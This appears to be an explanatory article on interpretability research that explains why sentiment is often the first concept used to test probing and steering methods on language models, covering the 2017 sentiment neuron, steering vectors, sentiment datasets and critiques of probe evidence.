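# Sentiment as the First Test Concept for Probing and Steering Language Models

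## What probing and steering are, and why researchers start with an easy concept

Probing and steering are two families of techniques for working with the internals of a language model, the kind of neural network that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Probing detects a property from the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Steering changes those numbers to push the model's output towards a property. Researchers who develop either kind of technique need a test concept, a property to try it on first, and they often choose sentiment, which is whether a text expresses a positive or negative attitude. Many of them hope eventually to detect or change something harder, especially deception, and they use sentiment to find out whether the technique works at all.

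### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, gradually adjusting the network's weights to improve its predictions of the next token. Nobody assigns a role to any part of the network. Northeastern University's *Week 2* course notes explain that networks are hard to interpret because the roles of single neurons emerge from training and can be arbitrary, redundant or a mixture of several meanings.

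The network works in layers. At every layer and every token, it computes an activation, a list of typically 768 to 12,288 numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector at each token called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Because the layers pass information along by adding to one vector, researchers can add something to it too, and the later layers will process the addition along with everything else.

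Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave models short film reviews on the pattern "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The natural next word is something like "great". Replacing "incredible" and "enjoyed" with "horrible" and "hated" changes it to something like "terrible". Somewhere between the adjective and the last token, the network has to carry information about whether the review is favourable or unfavourable.

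### The basic tools

Suppose an activation held only two numbers, and that it was (3, 1) after the favourable review and (−1, 1) after the unfavourable one. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives (4, 0). Whatever the reviews have in common, such as their topic and grammar, cancels out, so the difference should mostly reflect sentiment. Two texts like these, which differ mainly in the concept of interest, form a contrast pair.

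The first number varies along a direction, which we can write as a vector *d* of length one, here (1, 0). The strength of the concept in an activation *a* is the dot product *a · d*, which is 3 for the favourable review and −1 for the other.

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. A researcher trains it on reviews with known labels, and in this example it might learn to classify a review as positive whenever the first number exceeds 1.

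A steering vector *v* is a vector that the researcher multiplies by some strength α and adds to the activations while the model runs, so that *a* becomes *a* + α*v*. With *v* = (4, 0) and α = −1, the activation of the favourable review becomes (−1, 1), and the model should go on as if the reviewer had hated the film. A vector computed from a single pair is noisy, so many researchers average over many examples. One of the methods that Tigges and colleagues used takes the mean activation over many positive adjectives and subtracts the mean over many negative ones.

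Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. The researcher runs the model on "This movie was great" and stores the activations, then runs it on "This movie was terrible" and replaces the activations at one chosen place with the stored ones. If the logit difference, the gap between the scores for "good" and "bad", shifts towards "good", then the output depends on the activations at that place.

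Ablation deletes a component's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zeros or an average value. Directional ablation removes only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, so *a* becomes *a* − (*a · d*)*d*. If *d* is (1, 0), for example, (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). If the model relied on that direction alone to tell praise from blame, it should now do no better than chance on the review, while keeping whatever else it computed about the film.

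### The linear representation hypothesis

The two-number example assumed that sentiment lies along a straight line. This is a case of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode many properties as directions in their activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces interest in the idea to 2013 work on word vectors, where the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman". The name spread after Elhage and colleagues restated the idea in 2022. The survey counts two new papers using the phrase that year and 447 in 2025.

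The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit sums along a spiral. A weaker version claims only that some features are directions. This is surely right, but no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the claim doesn't cover that feature. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, place in the network, feature and set of texts for every claim of this kind. They also point out that evidence of a linear representation for one feature does not justify the same conclusion about another.

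*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, notes that steering by adding a vector works when the concept lies on a straight line in the model's representations, and examines the case where it doesn't. A method that assumes straight lines may work very well on sentiment but badly on a concept that lies on a curve, even if the code is correct.

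### Why an easy concept comes first

Suppose a researcher invents a new kind of probe, tests it on deception, and finds that it does little better than guessing. The researcher can't tell from this result whether the probe is bad, the model has no single internal property corresponding to deception, the definition of deception lumps together several different things, or the labels are wrong because nobody knows which of the model's statements were deceptive.

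Research on the board game Othello shows how easily a badly chosen concept can be mistaken for a failure of linear probing. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a network that had learned to predict moves from game records. As Lee and colleagues recount it, probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe to detect whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose to 99 per cent. They could find the mistake because the rules of Othello fix the true state of the board at every move.

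A negative result can mislead in the same way. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, which often appear together in training text. They found none between companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often. Someone who had tried the method only on chief executives would have concluded that it doesn't work.

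An easy concept rules out most of these alternatives. People largely agree on whether a review is favourable, labelled examples are plentiful, and a model that completes "I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is" with "terrible" evidently has the information somewhere. In 2017, researchers had already found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained on product reviews. If a new probe cannot find sentiment, the fault is probably in the probe. Success is weaker evidence that a tool works well, because the test is easy.

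Some researchers recommend this approach. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the Othello probes, suggests choosing a long-term goal for safe AI, then finding an objective proxy task that can be "studied today" and helps make progress toward that goal. He says that when researchers roughly know which concept they want to detect or manipulate, simple tools such as linear probes and steering vectors have worked better than the alternatives. Similarly, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes a grading scheme in which an interpretation method should first recover well-understood facts under controlled conditions before anyone relies on it in open-ended ones.

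### From a cheese vector to GPT-2-XL

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) took this approach, with cheese as its first test concept. The researchers studied a small network of 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained to move a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When it could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. This setting was close to ideal for a first attempt at steering because cheese is either in the maze or not, the researchers could make a perfect contrast pair by deleting it from the picture, and they could see the result in the mouse's route.

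They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse on its starting square both times. The "cheese vector" was the difference between the two sets of 32,768 activations about halfway through the network. They then subtracted this vector from the activations when the mouse was elsewhere in the maze. Across 100 mazes, this substantially lowered the probability of a step towards the cheese at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Oddly, adding the vector had no effect.

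It was less clear what the vector represented. Subtracting it often made the mouse behave as if there were no cheese at that spot, and a vector from one maze worked in another mainly when the cheese was in about the same place. Subtracting the vector therefore seems more like removing information about where the cheese is than reducing a general drive to find it.

Alex Turner, who supervised the project, conjectured that the same method would change properties such as niceness in language models. He first put the probability at 60 per cent, then lowered it to 35 per cent on 4 March 2023, after other vectors had failed in the maze. A colleague objected that if the idea was sound, the maze should yield more than one vector. Turner agreed, and decided he would be much more pessimistic if he could not find a second within a day. His first idea, which he gave a 30 per cent chance, worked. He took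 the difference between a maze with an open path to the top-right corner and the same maze without one, and the resulting vector drew the mouse to that corner. A vector from one maze also worked in others, and could be combined with the cheese vector without disrupting either effect. By 9 March, after more results and related work by others, he had raised his estimate to 65 per cent.

Turner then asked readers to predict which vectors the group would find in GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and offered four candidates: "truth-telling", "love", "accepting death" and "speaking French". When the group published its results on GPT-2-XL, the largest version of that model, it first demonstrated a vector made from the difference between "Love" and "Hate". Love was the candidate closest to sentiment, though the list also included truth-telling, which bears directly on honesty.

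### Three claims that a successful test might support

When a method succeeds on sentiment, readers can take away three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The method claim is that the technique works, meaning that the probe detects something real or the steering vector changes the output as intended. Even this claim needs a comparison with something that should fail. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) tested two ways of explaining language models and found that one, property inference, scored highly even on random or corrupted features, so a high score on sentiment would not have shown that the method worked. For steering and ablation, researchers usually compare against random directions of the same size.

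The representation claim is that the model encodes sentiment in a particular form, at a particular place, and uses it to produce its output. A good probe does not establish this. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, which probes can detect, from its use, which requires an intervention to show. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that, in image models, successfully telling two classes apart does not guarantee a consistent direction along which one can push an activation.

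Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, took directions for eight emotions, including joy and anger, in two small Qwen models. They trained probes to tell positive from negative tweets using only an activation's scores along those directions, and the probes were right about 89 and 91 per cent of the time. They then removed activation along the emotion directions and, for comparison, along random directions, matching the size of the change. Removing the emotion directions lowered the models' accuracy on tweets by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random ones. On sentences from film reviews the difference was about 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The emotion directions evidently contain a good deal of information about sentiment, but the models seem to rely on them only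 lightly when classifying it, perhaps because other directions carry the same information.

Interventions also have limits. Several distinct features can appear to drive the same behaviour, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that there is no principled way to pick out the true cause among them. The best vector for predicting a behaviour can also differ from the best one for steering it. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, therefore concludes that a failed steering attempt weakens a causal explanation but doesn't make the feature useless for detection. With the cheese vector, the claim about the method held up well, but researchers needed further experiments to narrow down exactly what the vector represented.

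The transfer claim, that the method will also work on harder concepts, matters most for safety, and a single test on sentiment gives it the least support. *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats transfer as an open problem in lie detection: how to argue that techniques developed in one context, or on current models, will work on future ones. Sanchez and Yu observe that researchers often validate interpretability methods on a handful of very specific examples, and they want a method tried on at least dozens of varied tasks.

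The course notes from Northeastern University advise students to try another concept from their list if their first does not respond well to steering. That is sensible advice for a term project. If researchers do the same and publish only the concept that responded, the published successes will overstate how often the method works, and concepts that are easy to steer, such as sentiment, will appear repeatedly.

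## Why sentiment is convenient to test on

Sentiment is a practical first test concept. Labeled examples are easy to get, the concept has two opposite ends, and single words often reveal it. Even small models can handle it because it is so common in their training text. After a researcher changes something inside the model, an independent classifier can score the output, and a reader can usually see the effect at once. Several of these advantages also make it easier for a method to pass the test for the wrong reason.

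### Free labels, and the datasets built on them

In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan tried to sort film reviews into positive and negative by machine. They called film reviews "experimentally convenient" because large collections were online and many reviewers gave a star rating that a program could extract, so nobody had to label the reviews by hand. They collected 752 negative and 1,301 positive reviews, by 144 writers, from an internet newsgroup. They removed the ratings from the text and set the neutral reviews aside. Each label records the reviewer's overall verdict on the film, regardless of the sentiment of individual sentences.

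Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) built a much larger collection from the film website IMDB for *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, partly because they had found correlations between the training and test examples in a smaller set that many researchers used. According to its documentation, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, the collection has 50,000 labelled reviews, half of them positive, and another 50,000 without labels. A review is labelled negative if its writer gave the film 4 out of 10 or less, and positive if they gave it 7 or more. No film has more than 30 reviews, and none appears in both the training and test halves, so a classifier gains nothing by memorising titles.

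Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) built the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, described in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, from 10,662 snippets of reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. They used a parser to divide the snippets into 11,855 sentences and 215,154 phrases. They then showed the phrases to paid raters in random order, and three people rated each one on a slider from very negative to very positive. Each label therefore records how a phrase strikes a reader who sees it alone, whereas the original snippets carried the writer's verdict on the whole film. Many sentences from clearly positive or negative reviews looked neutral to the raters.

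Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, used a larger dataset. They trained a language model on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews written between 1996 and 2014, without labels. They then tested what it had learned on smaller labelled sets, including 598,000 Yelp business reviews that other researchers had already sorted into two classes.

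### Two poles, and words that give them away

Sentiment has two opposite poles, since a negative review expresses disapproval and doesn't just lack praise. Many concepts have no such opposite. A text that isn't about chess could be about anything, so how it differs from a text about chess depends heavily on which text is chosen. With sentiment, swapping a single adjective gives a clean contrast pair. The two poles also provide a pair of opposing next words, which can be compared using a logit difference.

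Peter Turney, in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, used the two poles in 2002 to classify reviews without any labels. He scored each phrase by its associations with two words:

score(phrase) = MI(phrase, "excellent") − MI(phrase, "poor")

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much more often two expressions occur together than chance would predict. If the average score of the phrases in a review was above zero, the method counted the review as a recommendation. It was right for 74 per cent of 410 reviews, with accuracy ranging from 84 per cent for cars to 66 per cent for films. Researchers now also compute steering vectors by subtracting one pole from the other, though they subtract activations.

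Much of the information about a review's sentiment is in single words. Pang and colleagues asked two computer science students to list words that would reveal a reviewer's opinion. Counting the listed words classified 58 and 64 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers then looked at word counts in the reviews and drew up a list of fourteen items, which reached 69 per cent. It included the question mark, because unhappy reviewers ask things like "What was the director thinking?" A classifier given little more than which of 16,165 words each review contained reached 82.9 per cent.

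Word counts have remained hard to beat. Maas and colleagues reached about 88 per cent accuracy with them on IMDB. On the Yelp reviews, a linear classifier using single words and short phrases was 95.64 per cent accurate, slightly ahead of the 95.22 per cent that Radford and colleagues got from their network's activations. A probe that predicts sentiment from activations with 90 per cent accuracy may therefore be detecting a representation of the reviewer's opinion, or traces of words like "awful". To tell which, a researcher needs a word-count baseline, or test texts whose words suggest the wrong sentiment.

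In 2002, people seemed to find it fairly easy to tell a positive review from a negative one, but an expert on text classification expected machines to do rather badly at it. The kinds of classifier that Pang and colleagues tested had passed 90 per cent accuracy when sorting texts by topic, and they concluded that sentiment was harder. Sentiment was still attractive to study because the labels were free, though better models made the task easy only much later.

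### Practice in the training text, and competence in small models

Tigges and colleagues call sentiment pervasive in natural text, and reviews are the extreme case. To predict how a review will continue after "I returned it because", a model has to track whether the writer is pleased. Radford and colleagues trained their network to make such predictions on 38 billion bytes of review text.

"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" suggests that skip-thought, an earlier method for representing sentences, did poorly on consumer reviews because it had been trained on books. Its own network was therefore trained on Amazon reviews. That network reached 86.9 per cent accuracy on sentences from film reviews, against 79.5 per cent for the better version of skip-thought. On another dataset of positive and negative opinions, however, it scored 88.5 per cent and skip-thought 89.3. How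 easily a researcher can find sentiment in a model seems to depend partly on whether the model was trained on similar text.

Small models handle sentiment well enough for most experiments. Tigges and colleagues worked with models of 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For one experiment on a model with 1.4 billion, they kept only the Treebank phrases that the model could already classify correctly without seeing examples, and this removed just 17 per cent. A model of that size takes little compute to run repeatedly, which matters because activation patching needs a separate run for each component of the network. However, filtering the phrases means that the results describe only the cases that the model handles well.

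### Scoring the output

An experiment on a model's internals needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the tool under test, and such measures are easy to find for sentiment. To see what their sentiment direction had captured, Tigges and colleagues divided tokens from ordinary web text into 20 bins by their position along it and drew 20 tokens from each bin. They then asked GPT-4, a much larger model, to label each token in its context as positive, negative or neutral. They checked GPT-4's labels by hand only briefly, which is easier to accept for sentiment than for a concept that GPT-4 might label unreliably.

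Readers can also judge the sentiment of generated text for themselves. Radford and colleagues fixed a single number in their network at a positive value and let it generate reviews, one of which opens with "Best hammock ever!" With a negative value, the network produced a complaint about a blank package that includes the phrase "A waste of time and money." A quick look can mislead, since one of the negative samples begins "Great little item" and then turns to how hard the item is to put on the crib.

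### Good and bad in the psychology of word meaning

Long before language models, psychologists found that the distinction between good and bad dominates how people rate words. *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), by Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum, describes their method, the semantic differential. A person rates a concept on a series of seven-point scales between opposite adjectives. In one study, 100 students rated 20 concepts on 50 scales, including good–bad, large–small and fast–slow.

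The researchers then calculated how strongly each scale correlated with every other. If people who call something good also tend to call it beautiful, kind and clean, those four scales mostly measure one thing. The researchers used factor analysis to find a few such underlying factors. The strongest was evaluation, from good to bad, which accounted for 33.78 per cent of the total variance in the ratings. Potency (strong or weak) accounted for 7.62 per cent and activity (active or passive) for 6.24 per cent. In a second study, 40 other students matched pairs of adjectives without rating any concept, and evaluation was again the strongest factor.

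The size of the first factor depends partly on the choice of scales. Osgood and colleagues expected more factors to appear in a larger sample of scales "with less emphasis on the evaluative factor", and half of the variance remained unexplained. The evaluative factor is also closer to valence than to sentiment. For example, the word "thief" has negative valence even in a review that praises a film about thieves.

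The honest–dishonest scale loaded on the evaluation factor almost as strongly as good–bad did (0.85 against 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match). A researcher who builds a direction for honesty from words like "honest" and "dishonest" could easily end up with a direction for good and bad instead.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for Osgood's factors in recent language models. They studied the embedding matrix, the table that gives each token its vector before any layer has processed it. For each of 28 scales, they averaged the differences between the antonyms in ten pairs to get a direction, and measured where 301 words fell along it. Depending on the scale, these positions had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. In three Gemma models from Google, the strongest component was again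 good–bad. The top three components together held 40 to 55 per cent of the variance, compared with about 11 per cent if the 28 scales were unrelated. The second component ran from plain words to vibrant ones like "spicy", and did not match potency.

They also moved a word's vector along one scale and asked the model about another. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful", for example, made the model more likely to call it kind. This side effect was larger when the two directions were more closely aligned, and it averaged about 10 percentage points for the best-aligned pairs in the smallest model. A vector intended to change kindness may therefore get part of its effect by changing general goodness.

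Osgood's result fits the finding that models have a strong sentiment direction but doesn't explain it. An obvious explanation is that models learn the associations he measured from people's writing, but none of these studies tested this, for example by changing the training text and checking whether the direction weakened. In 2011, Maas and colleagues complained that word vectors learned from unlabelled text put "wonderful" close to "amazing" but didn't capture that both are the opposite of "terrible" and "awful". Those vectors also came from human writing, so such text doesn't guarantee a strong direction, and the learning method must matter too. The embedding matrix is also only the starting point. Tigges and colleagues found that directions from their toy reviews transferred best to the Treebank in the middle layers, after the model had begun to combine words.

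The three factors are in dispute. In *Ousiometrics*, Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2021) reanalysed ratings of more than 20,000 English words and phrases for valence, arousal and dominance, which are later versions of Osgood's factors. Researchers usually treat the three as independent, but valence and dominance correlated at 0.49 in these ratings, and at 0.72 in an earlier set of nearly 14,000 words. Dodds and colleagues argue that power, danger and structure describe the ratings better. Whichever set of factors is used, a direction computed from good and bad words probably also represents power to some extent.

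### Where the concept is less clean than it looks

The standard datasets divide neatly into positive and negative partly because researchers removed the texts in between. IMDB's labelled half has no reviews with 5 or 6 out of 10. Researchers who want two classes from the Treebank drop its neutral sentences, and *A New Approach for Measuring Sentiment Orientation based on Multi-Dimensional Vector Space* (2018) is left with 9,613 of the 11,855. The network that Radford and colleagues trained was right 91.8 per cent of the time on the two-class Treebank, but only 52.9 per cent when choosing among five grades from very negative to very positive. A two-class probe is trained without neutral texts, and its accuracy doesn't show where it would place one.

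Negation reverses the sentiment of a phrase but leaves the positive or negative word in place. Pang and colleagues tried marking every word between "not" and the next punctuation mark, so that the "good" in "not very good" would count as a different word, but this hardly changed the accuracy. Socher and colleagues built the Treebank partly to deal with such cases. They trained a network that combined words along the grammatical structure of the sentence. It raised accuracy on single sentences from 80 to 85.4 per cent and handled negation where methods that ignore word order failed. In a transformer, the sentiment measured at a negated word depends on the layer. When Tigges and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 model the words "You never fail", the activation at "fail" was on the negative side of the sentiment direction in the first layers and on the positive side several layers later. A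 probe on an early layer may therefore detect only the sentiment a word has on its own.

Sarcasm reverses the attitude without a "not" to mark it. A star rating still records what a sarcastic reviewer thought of the film, but a rater who sees only the phrase "a real masterpiece" cannot tell that the writer was joking.

Mixed reviews cause a different problem because one label has to cover the whole review. Pang and colleagues found many reviewers who build up an expectation and then overturn it. One lists a great plot and first-grade actors before deciding that the film "can't hold up". Another calls a film awful at some length and then writes "But I loved it." A probe that scores the sentence about the actors as positive is correct, but it is marked wrong because the review as a whole is labeled negative.

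It also matters whose attitude a text expresses. "I love this movie" praises a film, while "This is a love story" only describes one. Tigges and colleagues built two sets of test prompts, toy film reviews and toy stories. The reviews depend on the writer's opinion. In the stories, one character enjoys parties and another doesn't. Both go to a gala, and the model completes a sentence about how one of them feels, with "excited" or "nervous" as the candidates. The narrator doesn't approve or disapprove of anything. If the same direction drives the answers in both sets, it represents something broader than sentiment, perhaps valence.

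### Whether sentiment is really the default

Sentiment had become a standard test in text classification by the 2010s. *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (2014) introduced a general method for turning a text of any length into a vector, and tested it on IMDB reviews. A survey, *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017), used the Treebank to compare successive kinds of neural network, whose two-class accuracy had risen from 85.4 to 90.3 per cent. The papers by Pang and colleagues and by Socher and colleagues both won test-of-time awards. Pang and colleagues' paper had over 11,000 citations by May 2023, according to Skeptric's *Thumbs Up?* (2023), a blog post that repeats its experiments.

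Software and teaching also spread the use of sentiment data. TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, lists the IMDB reviews in its dataset catalogue, on the page *imdb reviews*. The University of Illinois assignment *Sentiment Analysis for IMDB Movie Reviews* uses the same data to introduce students to deep learning for language. Many people who later built probes would already have had labelled sentiment data to hand.

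For probing and steering, the evidence is more mixed. The 2017 sentiment neuron, the directions that Tigges and colleagues found in 2023 and the "Love" minus "Hate" vector for GPT-2-XL all support the idea that sentiment is the default test concept. But Kozlowski and colleagues cite two precedents for extracting directions from contrasts in large language models, and only one concerns sentiment. The other, a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, concerns refusal, a chat model's tendency to turn down requests. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that averages differences over many contrast pairs, and its leading example is factual against hallucinated answers. Northeastern University's course teaches steering with jokes and with a pair of prompts that ask the model to explain, or refuse to explain, how to bake cookies.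 Sentiment appears in the course only in passing.

The 2026 toolkit steerkit includes ready-made examples for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), verbosity, formality, refusal and three emotions, but none for plain sentiment. Its documentation, *Concept gallery*, mentions sentiment mainly as a possible source of error. If the positive and negative examples of a behaviour also differ in sentiment, a probe may learn sentiment instead of the behaviour.

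None of these works provides a count of the concepts on which researchers first tried each new method, but the examples suggest that sentiment was the usual choice for models that simply continue a text. Since 2023 it seems to have been one choice among several, alongside refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. The change may have come with chat models, which refuse and flatter in ways that GPT-2 did not, and whose developers care more about those behaviours than about the sentiment of film reviews. Large language models can also now grade a text for almost any property, so sentiment has lost much of the advantage of being easy to score.

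## Reading sentiment from activations: the sentiment neuron and later probes

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron in a language model whose activation tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Others soon showed that the same network also represented sentiment in many other places, and probes have since found it in many newer models. It has been harder to show that a model uses the information a probe can read.

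### How the neuron came to light

Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte (usually one character) in Amazon reviews. A recurrent network reads text in steps, here one byte at a time, and updates a running state at each step. This network's state consisted of 4,096 numbers, or units. Training took a month on four graphics processors.

To classify a text, the researchers ran the network over it, kept the state after the last byte and squashed every unit to a value between −1 and 1. They then trained a logistic regression on labelled examples. This is a linear classifier, and in today's terms it was a linear probe:

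P(positive) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b)

Here h₁ is the value of the first unit, w₁ is its weight, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability.

Training fits the weights to the labelled examples while penalising large weights. Radford and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to |w₁| + |w₂| + … . The common alternative, L2, is proportional to w₁² + w₂² + … . The choice of L1 helps explain why one unit stood out. Suppose a favourable review sets unit A to 1 and unit B to 0.5, and the classifier needs a total score of 1. A weight of 1 on A alone gives an L1 penalty of 1, while a weight of 2 on B alone gives a penalty of 2. Any mixture gives a penalty in between, so the penalty is smallest when B's weight is zero. The L2 penalty is smallest when both units are used, with weights of 0.8 on A and 0.4 on B.

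The researchers chose L1 regularization because it worked better with very few labelled examples. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier "used surprisingly few of the learned units". Looking closer, the researchers found one unit that predicted sentiment well by itself.

Using all the units, the classifier scored 91.8 per cent on the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank, beating the previous best of 90.2 per cent, which came from a combination of 30 models. It needed only 11 labelled examples to match one earlier network trained on 6,920, and 232 to match the previous best. On the IMDB reviews, the sentiment neuron's values formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A cut-off between them classified 92.30 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that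 this one unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network kept.

They also tracked the neuron's value through individual reviews. Words like "best" and "horrendous" changed it sharply, but it responded to more than single words. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and again at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral.

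### A search for sentiment

OpenAI said in its announcement that its team was "very surprised" to find an interpretable feature in a network trained only to predict the next character. The researchers were surprised by how the network represented sentiment, because they had been looking for that concept from the start. They wrote in their paper that they focused on sentiment analysis, tried to learn a representation that contained sentiment, and trained on a corpus "picked to have a similar distribution as our task of interest". The sentiment neuron is therefore poor evidence that a network trained on general text would single out sentiment before other concepts.

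The results were weaker on tasks further from reviews. The classifier scored 94.6 per cent at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, below the 95.5 per cent of the best supervised method. Another task was to judge how closely two sentences are related in meaning, using image and video descriptions such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". The network's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.792, well below the 0.858 of skip-thought, the older method trained on books.

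On the Yelp reviews, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and using ten thousand times as many added little more than one percentage point. Radford and colleagues thought that Amazon reviews had taught the network little about hospitality or atmosphere, which matter in reviews of businesses. They also suspected that a network reading byte by byte concentrates on the last few sentences of a long text.

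OpenAI called it an open question why the network represented sentiment in a single unit. Sentiment is probably useful for predicting the rest of a review, but this explains only why the network would represent it somewhere. The architecture may have encouraged the network to give a concept its own unit, because this type of network updates its state by multiplying each unit separately. Training the same network on a wider range of text would have shown how much the result depended on the reviews, and OpenAI listed this as future work.

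### Overwriting the neuron

The researchers also had the network write reviews while they fixed the neuron's value at +1 or −1 at every step. OpenAI described this as a "direct dial" for sentiment. This early example of steering tested whether the neuron affects what the network writes, which the classifier could not test.

The paper shows the effect in ten sample reviews, five for each setting, but does not measure it. The researchers did not report how often the output had the intended sentiment, or what happened when they overwrote a different unit. They also gave no figure for the unmodified network, which may write a lot of praise anyway because it was trained on product reviews. The samples make it plausible that the neuron influences the output, but they don't show how strongly, or whether the network depends on it.

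### Taking the neuron away

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim that one neuron held nearly all the information about sentiment. Using OpenAI's released weights, they trained classifiers on four sets of reviews. For each set, they compared classifiers that used all the units, all the units except the sentiment neuron, or the sentiment neuron alone.

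| Input to the classifier | Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 percentage points. On the Treebank, accuracy rose slightly, with about two more sentences classified correctly. The neuron alone did three points worse than the full set of units on the three collections of short texts, and less than one point worse on IMDB. Radford and colleagues had made this comparison on IMDB, the most favourable of the four datasets for their conclusion.

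Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron on the Treebank, and some other single units did almost as well as the sentiment neuron.

The original figures of 92.30 and 92.88 per cent are consistent with all of this. They show that the other units add little once a classifier has the sentiment neuron, as would happen if those units carried copies of the same information. An L1 penalty hides such copies, as it hid unit B in the example above. The claim that the neuron held almost all the sentiment information was therefore wrong. It was still an unusually good predictor for a single unit, and comparing one unit with a hundred favours the hundred. Donnelly and Roegiest also found a strongly predictive neuron when they retrained the network, this time with the opposite sign, so the result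 was not an accident of one training run.

They removed the neuron only from the input to their classifier and left the network itself unchanged. Their result is therefore about where sentiment can be found, and it leaves open whether the network could still write a convincing complaint without the neuron.

Donnelly and Roegiest also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Treebank, and accuracy with all the units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16 per cent. One added word had little effect on accuracy for the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten positive words reduced it to 50.30 per cent. When the classifier instead used the average state over the whole text, accuracy on the Treebank was lower at first, at 88.03 per cent, but was about 89 per cent with either word added. The final state evidently depends heavily on whatever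 the network read last, a weakness that ordinary test reviews had not revealed.

### From neurons to directions

A neuron is a direction with a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else. There is no general reason for a concept to line up with a single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when to expect this alignment.

Individual numbers have a special role when a network applies an operation to each of them separately, as the recurrent network did when it updated its state. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream of a transformer has no privileged basis. In principle, someone could rotate every vector in the stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and the model would produce exactly the same output. Each number in the stream would then mean something different, so its original meaning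 had no special status.

Even where individual neurons have a special role, many respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can use these to represent features if few are active at once, though the features interfere somewhat with one another. The researchers demonstrated this in very small networks trained on artificial data and left open how far it applies to real networks.

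A probe for sentiment in a transformer should therefore be free to choose any direction. An L1 penalty is also much less meaningful in the residual stream, because the number of zeros in a direction depends on the coordinate system.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, repeated something like the 2017 step on Meta's transformer Llama-3.2-3B. They trained probes to tell apart ten emotions, such as "furious" and "grateful", in short descriptions of situations. The best L1 probe was right 60.9 per cent of the time, and the best L2 probe 63.6 per cent. The L1 probe set only 63.4 per cent of its weights to zero, so no single unit or small group of units stood out. The comparison with 2017 is rough, because telling ten emotions apart would take more than one number in any network.

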